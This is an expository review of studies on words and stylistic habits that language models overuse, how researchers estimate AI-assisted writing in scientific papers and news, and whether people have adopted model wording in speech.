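ChatGPT's overuse of words like "delve" may not simply reflect how common they are in its pretraining text. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, examined 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overuses in scientific abstracts and that have recently spread in published ones. The words were far more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in collections of preprint abstracts, news and Wikipedia pages. The comparison is indirect because ChatGPT's actual training data isn't public.

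Juzek and Ward also checked a popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian English, through the people hired to rate ChatGPT's answers. They found no variety of English in which the 21 words were especially common, but they could easily have missed one because most of the national samples hold only about a million words. "Delve" occurred 0.58 times per million words in biomedical abstracts from 2020, and at that rate a sample would contain it once or not at all.

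Researchers can search the training data directly when a developer publishes it. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four models, including the open model Olmo. Nearly 90% of the stories used names such as Elias, Mara or Elara, settings such as lighthouses, or jobs such as clockmaker. All of these are rare in Olmo's pretraining and later training data. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that most stories in the data involve copyrighted characters or adult content, and that models tuned to avoid both fall back on the small remainder. The habit could then arise without raters preferring such details.

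Base models' grammar and vocabulary are closer to people's, which is further evidence that pretraining is not the main cause. It is less clear which later stage is responsible. Reinhart and colleagues attribute the change in style to instruction tuning, a term they use broadly enough to include people's ratings of answers. Juzek and Ward attribute the rise in marker words to preference training because nobody has shown that the other steps cause it. Both conclusions rest on comparing the first and last versions of Llama, which cannot separate the effects of the stages in between. In the Olmo family, which includes an intermediate version, Clark and colleagues found that rare word combinations increased from the base model to the instruction-tuned one and again in the version trained for reasoning, so at least some habits build up over several stages.

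Further training can also remove a habit. In a 2025 study by Dawkins and colleagues that Reinhart lists, models trained on real tweets lost most of their grammatical differences from human tweeters.

### Do raters prefer these words?

Juzek and Ward's explanation requires raters to prefer marker words, and they ran two experiments to look for such a preference. In the first, reported in 2024, 201 participants from India chose between short abstracts on the same research. ChatGPT-3.5 had written both abstracts in each pair, one with instructions to use some of the 21 words and the other with instructions to avoid them. Across 607 ratings, participants slightly favored the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.174). The only clear preference was against abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because participants already associated the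 word with ChatGPT. The design was also biased against the marker words, because forcing a word like "surpasses" into an abstract where it doesn't fit makes the abstract worse.

In their second experiment, in 2025, Juzek and Ward let the words occur naturally. Llama wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded versions that contained any of the most notorious words, such as "delve", or that fell outside 90 to 110 words. They scored each remaining word by dividing its percentage increase from base Llama to fully trained Llama by 1,000, then added up the scores in each version. "Nuanced", up 8,343%, scores 8.3 points. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract and kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps. In these pairs, the high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring versions averaged 1.7.

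They recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. Nearly half failed attention or speed checks or finished too few items, and excluding them left 4,039 ratings. The 52.4% preference for the word-rich versions is based on these ratings.

That result is weaker than it looks. In Juzek and Ward's main test, the probability of getting it by chance alone is below 1%, but the test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their regression, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split. The high significance they report for the regression is for the difference from zero, not from 50%.

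When the version with more marker words contained "nuanced", readers chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Readers may be put off by marker words they recognize and mildly drawn to those they don't, which would fit the reaction to "delve" in the first experiment.

Nobody has yet trained a model on choices like these and shown that the marker words become more frequent. The companies' rating data are private, and other features of style may accompany the words. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues that attributes the overuse of boldface and lists to preference training. The most direct evidence is OpenAI's audit of its "Nerdy" reward. OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet during training the use of "goblin" increased by nearly the same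 proportion in answers written without the instructions as in answers written with them. A reward for style in one setting can therefore change a model's style in others. How often this happens with ordinary words is unknown outside the companies.

### Training that rewards short answers

Clark and colleagues propose another cause for the dense grammar of recent models. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code rewards a correct answer whether or not the text is easy to read. If training also favors using few tokens, a model could learn to compress its sentences.

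They tested the mechanism on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they trained with reinforcement learning to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The model could phrase each sentence in a longer or a shorter way, for example with or without an optional "that". Some runs penalized longer sentences. With any such penalty, and nothing to hold the model near its original behavior, it dropped "that" more than 98% of the time, both in the constructions it had practiced and in similar new ones. People use both forms and tend to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

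The preference for short forms spread to only one of four unrelated constructions, the choice between forms of the genitive. The shift was more gradual when Clark and colleagues added a term that kept the model close to its starting point. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar as a side effect. It is a guess that the large developers' models got their habits this way, and preference training has often pushed models towards longer answers instead.

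### Habits that change between versions

Developers can remove a habit once they know its cause, though it takes time. In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy setting, removed the reward that favored creature words, and filtered those words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. When employees noticed mentions of goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction to limit them.

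The em dash has the longest history of such repairs. For a long time ChatGPT kept using it even when users asked it to stop. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that the model would now obey if users put the request in their custom instructions, as heise online reported in *Sam Altman: ChatGPT uses fewer em dashes*, but the default style did not change. By September 2026, according to Druck, GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. If a text was written by either Astra or a person using em dashes at the old human rate, each em dash in it now favors the person by about 8 to 1.

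Anthropic's models went through a similar change in a single step. IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026) gives counts from Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Claude Opus 5 used 15.2 em dashes per 1,000 words and its successor, Opus 5.5, used 0.8. Semicolons fell from 6.10 to 1.64, and the average sentence shortened from 12.14 words to 10.03. Opus 5.5 also had lower values than Opus 5 in 19 of Clark and colleagues' 21 comparisons of hard-to-read constructions, and the difference was clear in eight of them.

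Vocabulary changed less than em-dash use. Franzen reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026) that Graphite's measure of distance from human word use fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 still uses 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as human writers do. Graphite's October update to *AI Tells* (2026) shows that GPT's word choice moved further from that of human writers over the same period, even as GPT lost its best-known markers.

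A model can also lose a well-known habit without sounding more human. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put the same 900 questions to Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, without extra style instructions. Em dashes fell from 6.4 per answer in Fable 5.1 to about one in every 20 answers in Fable 5.2, 爱范儿 reports, and the answers became 43% shorter. Yet in comparisons of which model sounded more natural, the newer one had an estimated win rate of only 25%. Anthropic has not said which change in training removed the dashes.

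## Published text before and after ChatGPT: word counts and variety

Writers rarely disclose whether a model helped them write a published text, but researchers can estimate how far model writing has spread by counting marker words across a whole collection.

### Counting the surplus

In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) measured changes in word use the way epidemiologists estimate pandemic deaths, by projecting the usual number from earlier years and counting the excess. They used 14.4 million English abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They then extended a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 shares to 2024, leaving out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected it.

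If *p* is the share they observed in 2024 and *q* the share they projected, two figures describe the surplus:

gap = *p* − *q*  ratio = *p* / *q*

The ratio of actual to projected frequency is useful for finding rare words, such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as projected, and "underscores", which was 10.9 times as common. The gap between the two frequencies highlights words that were already common. For example, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than projected.

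A gap also sets a minimum for the share of abstracts that LLMs have processed. If LLMs caused the entire surplus of "potential", they must have processed at least 4.5% of abstracts. The true share is probably much higher, since many processed abstracts don't contain that word. Kobak and colleagues therefore pooled words and counted the abstracts that contained at least one of them. A group of 222 rare words gave a gap of 11.1 percentage points, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "across", gave 11.0. The published version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025), puts the minimum for 2024 at 13.5% of abstracts, and at up to 40% in some subgroups.

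Vocabulary also changes without language models, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same calculation for every year back to 2013. "Zika" was 40 times as common as projected in 2017, and Covid pushed the number of surplus words to 189 in 2021. The first half of 2024 had 382. During Covid the surplus words named subjects, such as "respiratory". In 2024, unlike in any earlier year, almost all of them were style words that would fit a paper on any subject, and two thirds of the style words were verbs.

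The minimum was 4% or less for authors in the United Kingdom and Australia and above 15% for those in China, South Korea and Taiwan. Some of this difference may come from editing. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may use LLMs just as often but notice and delete the odd-sounding words, so a word count would miss that use.

### Estimating a share without judging any single text

Surplus counts need no sample of model writing. The mixture method does, and in return it gives an estimate of the share instead of a minimum. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, describes how it works for scientific papers. Liang and collaborators built two reference collections, one of papers from before ChatGPT and one of text that an LLM had produced from papers. Word frequencies in the first give the probability *P*(*s*) that a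 person would write a sentence *s*, and those in the second give the probability *Q*(*s*) that a model would. If a share α of the sentences in a new collection comes from a model, then

probability of sentence *s* = (1 − α) × *P*(*s*) + α × *Q*(*s*)

The program estimates α by finding the value that makes the whole collection most probable. A sentence with several marker words raises the estimate slightly and a sentence of a kind that models rarely produce lowers it, but the program doesn't classify either one as human or model text. Classifying each sentence with an ordinary detector can give unreliable estimates. When Liang's team ran detectors sentence by sentence on mixtures of human and model text, two of them, RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT, gave nearly the same estimate whatever the true share of model text was.

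The team tested the mixture method on papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, after replacing between 0% and 25% of the text with model text. The estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. They then applied the method to 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024, taken from the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv and from 15 journals in the Nature group. By the end of that period, LLMs had substantially modified an estimated 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts and 19.6% of those in introductions. In mathematics, the figures were 7.7% and 4.1%. Having an LLM only proofread a text raised the estimate by about one point, so these figures mostly reflect heavier rewriting.

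Each estimate includes a few percentage points of error. For November 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT, the method already gave 2.4% for computer science and 3.4% for the Nature journals. The reference text is a larger problem, because *Q* depends on which model the researchers used and what they asked it to do. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point to two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 that produced estimates of 18% and 35%.

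### Nine biomedical papers in ten

Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the PubMed study, went back to surplus words and tried to turn the minimum into an estimate. They used 379 marker words from the earlier study and the full text of 1,194,287 papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. Let β be the share of papers that an LLM helped to write, and let *p*(human) and *p*(LLM) be the shares of unaided and assisted papers that contain a given word. The share of all papers that contain it is then

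*q* = (1 − β) × *p*(human) + β × *p*(LLM)

and solving for β gives

β = (*q* − *p*(human)) / (*p*(LLM) − *p*(human))

The projection from earlier years supplies *p*(human), but nobody can observe *p*(LLM). It cannot be more than 1, though, and putting 1 in its place gives the smallest β that fits the data:

β ≥ (*q* − *p*(human)) / (1 − *p*(human))

For example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against a projected 33%. The older method takes this 17-point gap as the minimum share of abstracts that LLMs processed. But a third of the processed abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so they didn't add to the gap. Dividing 0.17 by 0.67 corrects for this and raises the minimum to 25%.

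For a large group of words, the minimum is close to the true value, because almost every LLM-assisted text contains at least one of them, so *p*(LLM) is nearly 1. Holzwarth and colleagues tried groups of different sizes, discarded those with large statistical errors, and kept the one that gave the highest result. In simulations with a known true value, the result was always within two percentage points of it.

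It found signs of an LLM somewhere in the text of 19% of real papers in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. For abstracts alone, the December figure was 68%. A typical paper has about 5,200 words, so one reworked passage may be enough for it to count. In random passages of 255 words, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. Surveys make the high figures more believable. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents used LLMs for help with writing.

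The estimate is sensitive to small changes in how people write unaided. To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed group of 251 marker words. At least one of them appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025, which gives an estimate of 68%. The formula assumes that about 84% of papers would have contained such a word without any LLMs. If people's own changing habits had raised that share to 90%, the estimate would be only 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they expect changes in people's own vocabulary to be smaller and slower than the effect of LLM editing. The surveys suggest that they are roughly right, but the straight-line projection becomes less reliable each year after 2022.

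### Full texts across the sciences

Biomedicine is not typical of all research. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI, whose journals cover most of science, for 80 terms associated with LLMs. This is the share of articles containing some of them, in percent:

| Term | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
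|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| enhance | 28.1 | 29.2 | 37.1 | 52.1 | 65.3 |
| underscores | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 22.8 |
| underscoring | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 17.2 |
| intricate | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| meticulously | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| delve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| thus | 58.6 | 57.1 | 57.2 | 56.5 | 52.8 |

Between 2021 and 2022, 61 of the 80 terms became slightly less common, so there was no general trend towards them before ChatGPT. Only four became less common between 2023 and 2024. In 2025, 30 of the 80 did, including "delve" and "intricate", while others kept becoming more common. Thelwall and Kousha included "thus" because chatbots had suggested it as a typical LLM term, but it became less common, as did "moreover" and "furthermore". They suspect that LLMs avoid such words.

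Averaged over all 80 terms, the share of articles containing a term rose by 12 percentage points in the journal *Information* but by 2 in *Universe*. The rises tended to be smaller in life science journals and larger in social science, electronics and environmental science journals. Article length also affects these counts, because a long article has more chances to contain a word. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), which covers PubMed Central, reports that forms of "underscore" appeared in 44% of review articles in 2025, which tend to be much longer than research papers, and in 29.9% of research papers.

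### News and other languages

The rise is much smaller outside science. Juzek used GPT-4.1 mini's continuations of news sentences to find the 20 content words it overused most in each of 34 languages, then counted those words in real news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. They became more common in 26 of the languages, by 15.1% on average across all 34. A comparison set of 20 words per language that the model and journalists used about equally often became 4.5% less common. The overused words rose by 88.9% in Romanian, 70.8% in German and 25.5% in English, but fell by 33.2% in Persian, 29.9% in Japanese and 22.2% in Korean.

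Juzek reports that the change is statistically significant in every language, but with several billion words almost any difference would be. A more serious problem is that the collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of which outlet published them, and a change in the mix of outlets from year to year could create either a rise or a fall. The average also depends on the length of the word list, falling to 9.9% with the top 50 words per language instead of the top 20. It is uncertain why news changed less than science, but Juzek suggests that journalists usually write in a language they have mastered, whereas many scientists have to publish in a foreign one.

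The drop in Korean news seems odd compared with Korean research writing. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, applied the surplus method to 398,296 Korean-language abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. Because Korean verbs take many endings, Lee counted dictionary forms instead of written words, and projected each form's frequency from 2018–2022 data. As a check, Lee ran the method on target years before ChatGPT, when any surplus must be a false alarm. The false surplus for groups of words was at most 2.9 points.

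In Korean abstracts, the marker words showed no unusual change in 2023, began to climb in late 2024, rose steeply through 2025 and levelled off in mid-2026. By then *sisahada* ("suggest") appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, against a projected 5.3%, while the plainer *araboda* ("look into") had fallen to about a quarter of its projected share. From a group of such words, Lee calculated that LLMs had processed at least 7.8% of abstracts in 2024, 20.6% in 2025 and 33.0% in 2026. Like Mosteller and Wallace, Lee split the material, choosing the words on half of the journals and testing them on the other half. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator gives 72.1% for 2026 on the same material, more than double Lee's figure.

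Part of the surplus could reflect new research topics. When Lee kept only the words that three language models all independently classed as style, 14.7 of the 33.0 points remained. Pairing each 2026 abstract with the most similar older abstract from the same journal left the result almost unchanged at 34.1. So at least some of the change, and possibly nearly all of it, is stylistic.

The rise in abstracts and the fall in news can both be real. Juzek's news data end in 2024, when the Korean abstracts had barely begun to change, and an unstable mix of news outlets could cause a fall on its own. English abstracts of the same Korean articles had already gained marker words in 2023, which is consistent with authors using LLMs first for their English and about a year later for their Korean.

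### Who chose the word?

All these estimates depend on the assumption that people who write without a model did not contribute to the surplus. Lee states this assumption and lists what could violate it, including a coincidental change in academic style, new journal requirements, and authors imitating a style they have read elsewhere. Lee tested several of these possibilities but concedes that no test in the study can distinguish a model's text from text by a person who learned the style from models. If some authors have adopted the marker words themselves, the estimates of LLM use are too high. The surplus used to estimate LLM use cannot also serve as evidence of that adoption.

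Patterns within single documents help a little in distinguishing model rewriting from changes in writers' own vocabulary. Lee found that 7.3% of the 2026 abstracts with a rising marker word also contained *salpyeoboda* ("look over"), one of the plain verbs in decline, compared with 12.7% of the other abstracts. If writers had been picking up new words one at a time, old and new words should appear together more often. Instead, whole abstracts seem to switch style, as they would if a model had rewritten them. Writers who had absorbed the entire style could produce the same pattern, but it seems less likely that so many would do so within two years.

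The decline of "delve" is just as hard to interpret because it could have several causes. One possible cause is that writers now avoid the word because it is notorious. Lee cites work by Geng and Trotta, who found that "delve" became less common in abstracts after it had been widely discussed as a sign of ChatGPT, while less famous markers continued to spread. Authors who delete "delve" from a model's draft lower the word's count without relying on the model any less.

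New models may also have stopped using it. To check which words models prefer, Lee had three OpenAI models, Claude Sonnet 5 and the Korean model EXAONE 3.5 write, edit or translate 1,437 abstracts. EXAONE, released in December 2024, favored the marker words that had peaked in real abstracts that year. In 2026 those words were becoming less common ("contribute" fell from 11.9% of abstracts to 7.8%), and they had been replaced by words such as "structural", which appeared in 15.1% of abstracts against a projected 2.5%. This is good evidence that marker words change as the models do, at least in Korean. English could be similar, given how much GPT and Claude have changed between versions.

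The third possibility is that people have changed how they use models, for instance by asking for plainer prose or by having models polish drafts instead of writing them. Nobody has measured how much this matters.

None of the three means that LLM use is falling. In the MDPI articles, "underscoring" more than doubled in the same year that "delve" more than halved, and the estimate by Holzwarth and colleagues rose by 25 points. Lists of marker words therefore go out of date. A study that tracks the marker words of 2024 will miss some of the model text of 2026, which makes its estimate too low, while imitation by human writers makes it too high. Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger.

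### Has published writing become less varied?

Variety has to be measured separately from word frequency, because a few dozen fashionable words, such as "underscore," can become more common in a collection of texts while everything else stays as diverse as before.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) uses 318,490 stories from a creative writing forum on Reddit, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch, and 80,238 computer science abstracts from arXiv. All three collections start in January 2018. The Patch articles end in November 2023 and the other two in November 2024.

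The researchers computed five measures of complexity for every text. Four concern vocabulary, such as the share of words that are distinct and the number of words that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they calculated the variance of each measure across the texts and averaged the five variances. Three stories with 40%, 50% and 60% distinct words have a higher variance than three with 49%, 50% and 51%. A falling variance means that texts are becoming more alike in complexity, whether their average complexity rises or falls. The average rose over the same period.

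They asked two questions of these series. One was whether the trend changed when ChatGPT came out, which they tested with the model

variance = constant + *a* × time + *b* × (1 after release, 0 before) + *c* × (time since release)

where *a* is the existing trend, *b* a sudden jump and *c* a change in the slope. The other was whether AI use predicts variance. To measure AI use they ran Binoculars, a detector based on perplexity, and then applied a Granger test. This test checks whether past values of one series improve the forecast of another beyond what the second series' own past provides.

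| Collection | Trend before release (*a*) | Jump at release (*b*) | Change in slope (*c*) | Does AI use predict variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | Falling (−0.0008) | None detected | −0.0014 | Yes (p = 0.036) |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | −0.0021 | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Patch local news | Rising (0.0003) | −1.41 | −0.0022 | No (p = 0.114) |

Variety declined after the release in all three collections, but each result has a weakness. The abstracts had been growing more alike since at least 2018, so ChatGPT can at most have sped up a process with other causes, though the decline did become nearly three times as steep. In the news articles, the drop came at the moment of release, when few local reporters could have been using ChatGPT, so something else about the site may have changed. The change in slope there is barely significant (p = 0.049).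 The failed prediction for news is not strong evidence against an effect, because the data include only 12 months after the release and the test estimated many coefficients from them.

The Reddit result looks the clearest of the three, but its Granger test uses the previous 20 months to predict each month, and about 38 of the 62 months it predicts come before ChatGPT existed. For those months, the estimated share of AI text must be mostly false positives from the detector, so the test can find a statistical link that has little to do with people using LLMs. Sourati and colleagues describe their findings as an association, and this part of their study doesn't support a stronger claim. They also ran an experiment in which models rewrote older texts, which gives more direct evidence about cause.

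*Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared about 33,000 English news articles from 2018 with about 29,000 from 2024 and found no clear loss of variety on three measures of vocabulary. The average share of distinct words in a moving window of 50 words was 0.880 in 2018 and 0.881 in 2024, and the Maas index, which adjusts the count of distinct words for the length of the text, hardly changed. On these two measures, the differences between the years were about as small as those between halves of the same year's articles, which the study compared to see how much change to expect by chance. Style words typical of LLMs did rise, from 0.230% of all words to 0.347%, so the influence of models had reached the news.

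The third measure is the average number of words a text runs before repetition pushes the share of distinct words below 0.72, so a higher value means more variety. It rose from 214 to 255, far more than chance would explain. Fitterer and colleagues think LLMs may be responsible, since writing assistants tend to replace repeated words with synonyms.

This does not contradict Sourati and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Fitterer and colleagues measured variety within each article and averaged the results, which cannot show whether the articles grew more alike. They conclude that their measures were probably unsuited to a large collection. Sourati and colleagues compared texts with one another, but only on complexity, and two stories can be equally complex without sharing a phrase or an idea.

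Studies of scientific papers also provide evidence of convergence. Holzwarth and colleagues tracked 251 marker words. In 2022, before LLMs were in wide use, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of these words, compared with 79% of papers from other countries. By 2025 the shares were 96% and 95%. The gap narrowed partly because shares so close to 100% have little room to differ, but the 16-point rise in papers from other countries is large. Whether this convergence is a loss is debatable, because it also means that non-native authors can now publish in the same style as their native-speaking colleagues.

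Liang used embeddings to compare the meaning of computer science abstracts. LLMs had modified an estimated 23.0% of the sentences in abstracts that closely resembled another abstract, compared with 18.7% in more distinctive ones. Crowded fields could produce this gap without LLMs having any effect on similarity, if researchers there write similar papers and also use LLMs to publish faster. In that case, the abstracts with more LLM text should also have been closer to abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT was available. Liang's team found hardly any difference in similarity to the 2022 abstracts, but a clearer one when they compared abstracts from 2023 with each other. Liang takes this as suggestive evidence that LLM use itself makes abstracts more alike.

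## Speech and writing produced without a model: have people taken up the style?

Unscripted speech is the best place to check whether people have taken up the models' style, because speakers choose their own words, while a model may have written or edited a published abstract. Marker words should have become more common in conversation since late 2022 if people have absorbed the models' vocabulary, but not if the surplus in print comes only from models writing and editing.

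Much public speech starts out as text, however. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared more than 30,000 machine learning papers with 1,000 conference talks and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both. But conference speakers often write out their talks, and some may have a model do it, so the rise in the talks could come from speakers reading model-written text aloud.

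The same doubt applies to a much larger set of 360,445 academic talks from the YouTube channels of research institutions. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that "delve", "comprehend", "boast" and "meticulous" all became more frequent in these talks after ChatGPT came out. Because most such talks are prepared, the researchers base their main case on podcasts.

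### Podcasts compared with a synthetic control

Yakura and colleagues have expanded their study since 2024, and it now covers English-language podcasts from January 2017 to April 2026. They kept episodes with at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute slice. This removes audiobooks and sermons, but two hosts can still read from a script, so they had three people rate clips from 1 (clearly scripted) to 4 (clearly spontaneous) based on filler words, repetitions, corrections and hesitations. They trained a classifier on the ratings and kept the 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours) that scored above 3. They transcribed all of them with the same program, because YouTube's own transcripts show a sudden rise in "um" around May 2020 that probably reflects a change of software.

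To find out which words ChatGPT favors, they had three GPT models polish scientific abstracts and compared the results with the originals. If *p* is the share of texts that contain a word, the word's odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and

GPT score = ln(odds in the polished texts) − ln(odds in the originals)

The odds of "delve" appearing were more than 50 times as high after polishing (a score above 4), and the odds of "boast" and "meticulous" were about 12 times as high (scores above 2.5).

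A before-and-after comparison cannot show what would have happened to "delve" without ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues estimated this with a synthetic control, a comparison series built from similar cases. Economists use the method when, for example, one state adopts a policy and a weighted mix of other states can stand in for that state without it. Here a mix of other words stands in for "delve". The researchers picked the 100 words whose frequency had moved most like that of "delve" before the release. They left out words that ChatGPT over- or underuses, and also the 20 words closest in meaning, since "delve" might be replacing some of those. Then they weighted the words so that the average tracked "delve" as closely as possible up to November 2022. For each later month,

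gap = log₁₀(actual frequency) − log₁₀(frequency of the mix)

where frequency is the share of episodes that contain the word. A gap of 0.3 means that the word is about twice as common as the mix predicts.

Such a gap could open by chance, so they repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, as though ChatGPT favored it. They counted how many of those words, *r*, departed from their own mixes at least as sharply as "delve" did, which gives

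p = (*r* + 1) / (100 + 1)

For "delve" in the academic talks p was 0.010, the lowest value this test can return, so none of the 100 words matched it.

In the podcasts, use of "delve" rose by about 44% and later fell below its old level. Use of words with high GPT scores generally accelerated after ChatGPT's release, though words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer. The rise was earliest and strongest in science and technology podcasts, with signs of it in education and business. The timing is specific to ChatGPT's launch, and the words have no obvious connection to AI, unlike "GPU" or "prompt", which also became more common.

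This is the best evidence so far that marker words have entered speech on a large scale. The method assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the comparison words, which nobody can check. If it did, favored words still gained on neutral ones, but by an uncertain amount. Some scripted speech will also have gone undetected. The classifier covers only the middle 12.5 minutes of an episode, so it can miss a written introduction, and no audio test can identify a guest who rehearsed answers with a chatbot.

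### A smaller sample with no comparison series

Anderson and colleagues took a more hand-picked approach. They chose 17 popular science and technology podcasts, listened to a sample episode of each to check that people were speaking freely, and collected equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. The result was 1,326 episodes and 22.1 million words. Of 34 marker words from earlier research, 20 occurred at all. Fourteen of these became more common, five of them significantly, and six became less common, two of them significantly. These are some of the rates per million words:

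| Word | Before 2022 | After 2022 | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.47 | 3.53 | Yes |
| boast | 0.82 | 1.98 | Yes |
| align | 18.77 | 25.64 | Yes |
| significant | 39.74 | 46.63 | Yes |
| delve | 2.93 | 4.30 | No |
| realm | 22.25 | 18.33 | Yes |
| crucial | 19.05 | 14.37 | Yes |

Among 87 synonyms of the marker words, 42 became more common and 45 became less common, with no clear overall change. So use of the marker words changed differently from use of ordinary words with similar meanings.

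Combined use of the 20 marker words rose only 4%, though, from about 214 to 223 uses per million words, because the biggest gains were in rare words. "Boast" more than doubled, from roughly 9 uses per million to 23. At such low rates, a few advertisements could make a difference, and Anderson and colleagues say that they could not remove every scripted promotion from the middle of an episode. They also matched the number of episodes but not the number of words. The *Lex Fridman* podcast supplied 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards, so part of the change could reflect how one host and his guests talk.

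Use of "delve" rose by 47%, close to the figure Yakura and colleagues reported, but in a sample this size the rise could be due to chance. The agreement is encouraging because the two teams selected their podcasts differently.

Anderson and colleagues make no claim about the cause. They have no estimate of what people would have said had ChatGPT never existed, and many marker words were already becoming more common in writing before 2022. Models may have amplified a trend that people started. Use of "align" probably rose in part because podcast guests talk more about aligning AI with human values.

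### Carrying a chatbot's words into later speech

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether a chatbot's word choices cause people to change their own. They had 496 participants play a picture game with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup" and "fix" or "repair", to use throughout the game. In each of 12 rounds, the chatbot described one of six pictures, and the participant tried to identify it and then described the correct picture aloud.

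The chatbot then left. After three minutes of number and spatial puzzles, participants described three new pictures aloud for an imagined future player. Their use of the chatbot's words was up by 36 percentage points. When asked to choose between the two synonyms, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean the game had no effect. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

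So people can pick up a model's wording without noticing and use it after the model is gone. The experiment doesn't show how long this lasts, because the test came minutes later. The test was also part of the same game, where it makes sense to stick to "mug" if the next player may have learned the same terms. Participants already knew both words in each pair, and starting to say "delve" in conversation is a bigger change than saying "mug" for "cup".

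### People adapt to a model about as much as to each other

People also drift towards the wording of the people they talk to, usually without noticing. Linguists call this accommodation. A model might influence people's wording more than a human partner would because it sounds fluent and authoritative, or less because people know they are typing to a machine.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured it in real ChatGPT conversations from 2 to 10 exchanges long, with up to 5,000 in each of eight languages. The score asks whether a feature, such as a negation, is more likely in a reply when the previous message contained it:

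score = P(reply has the feature, given that the previous message had it) − P(reply has the feature)

For negations in English, users scored 0.081. They were 8.1 percentage points more likely than usual to use one after ChatGPT had. Here are the average scores in English, with two collections of conversations between people for comparison:

| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
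| ChatGPT, to a user | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| A user, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| A person, in everyday dialogue | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| A person asking for technical help | 0.022 | 0.104 |

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, but ChatGPT adapted to users far more. This imbalance appeared in all eight languages studied, though the conversations between people were only in English.

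Differences in message length make the comparison less reliable. If a share *m* of the model's messages contain a feature, a user's score for that feature cannot exceed 1 − *m*. When *m* is high, few replies follow a message without the feature, so there is little to compare the other replies with. An exchange with ChatGPT averages about 430 tokens, compared with fewer than 30 in the everyday dialogues, and a long answer contains nearly every type of function word. Users' scores may therefore understate how much they adapt to the model.

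The scores also describe single replies, so they cannot show whether any effect on the user lasts after the chat ends. Blevins found no consistent rise during a conversation. Chen and colleagues, whom Blevins cites, found that users' choice of personal pronouns moved closer to GPT-4o's from turn to turn in 1,319 English conversations, but the other features they measured did not.

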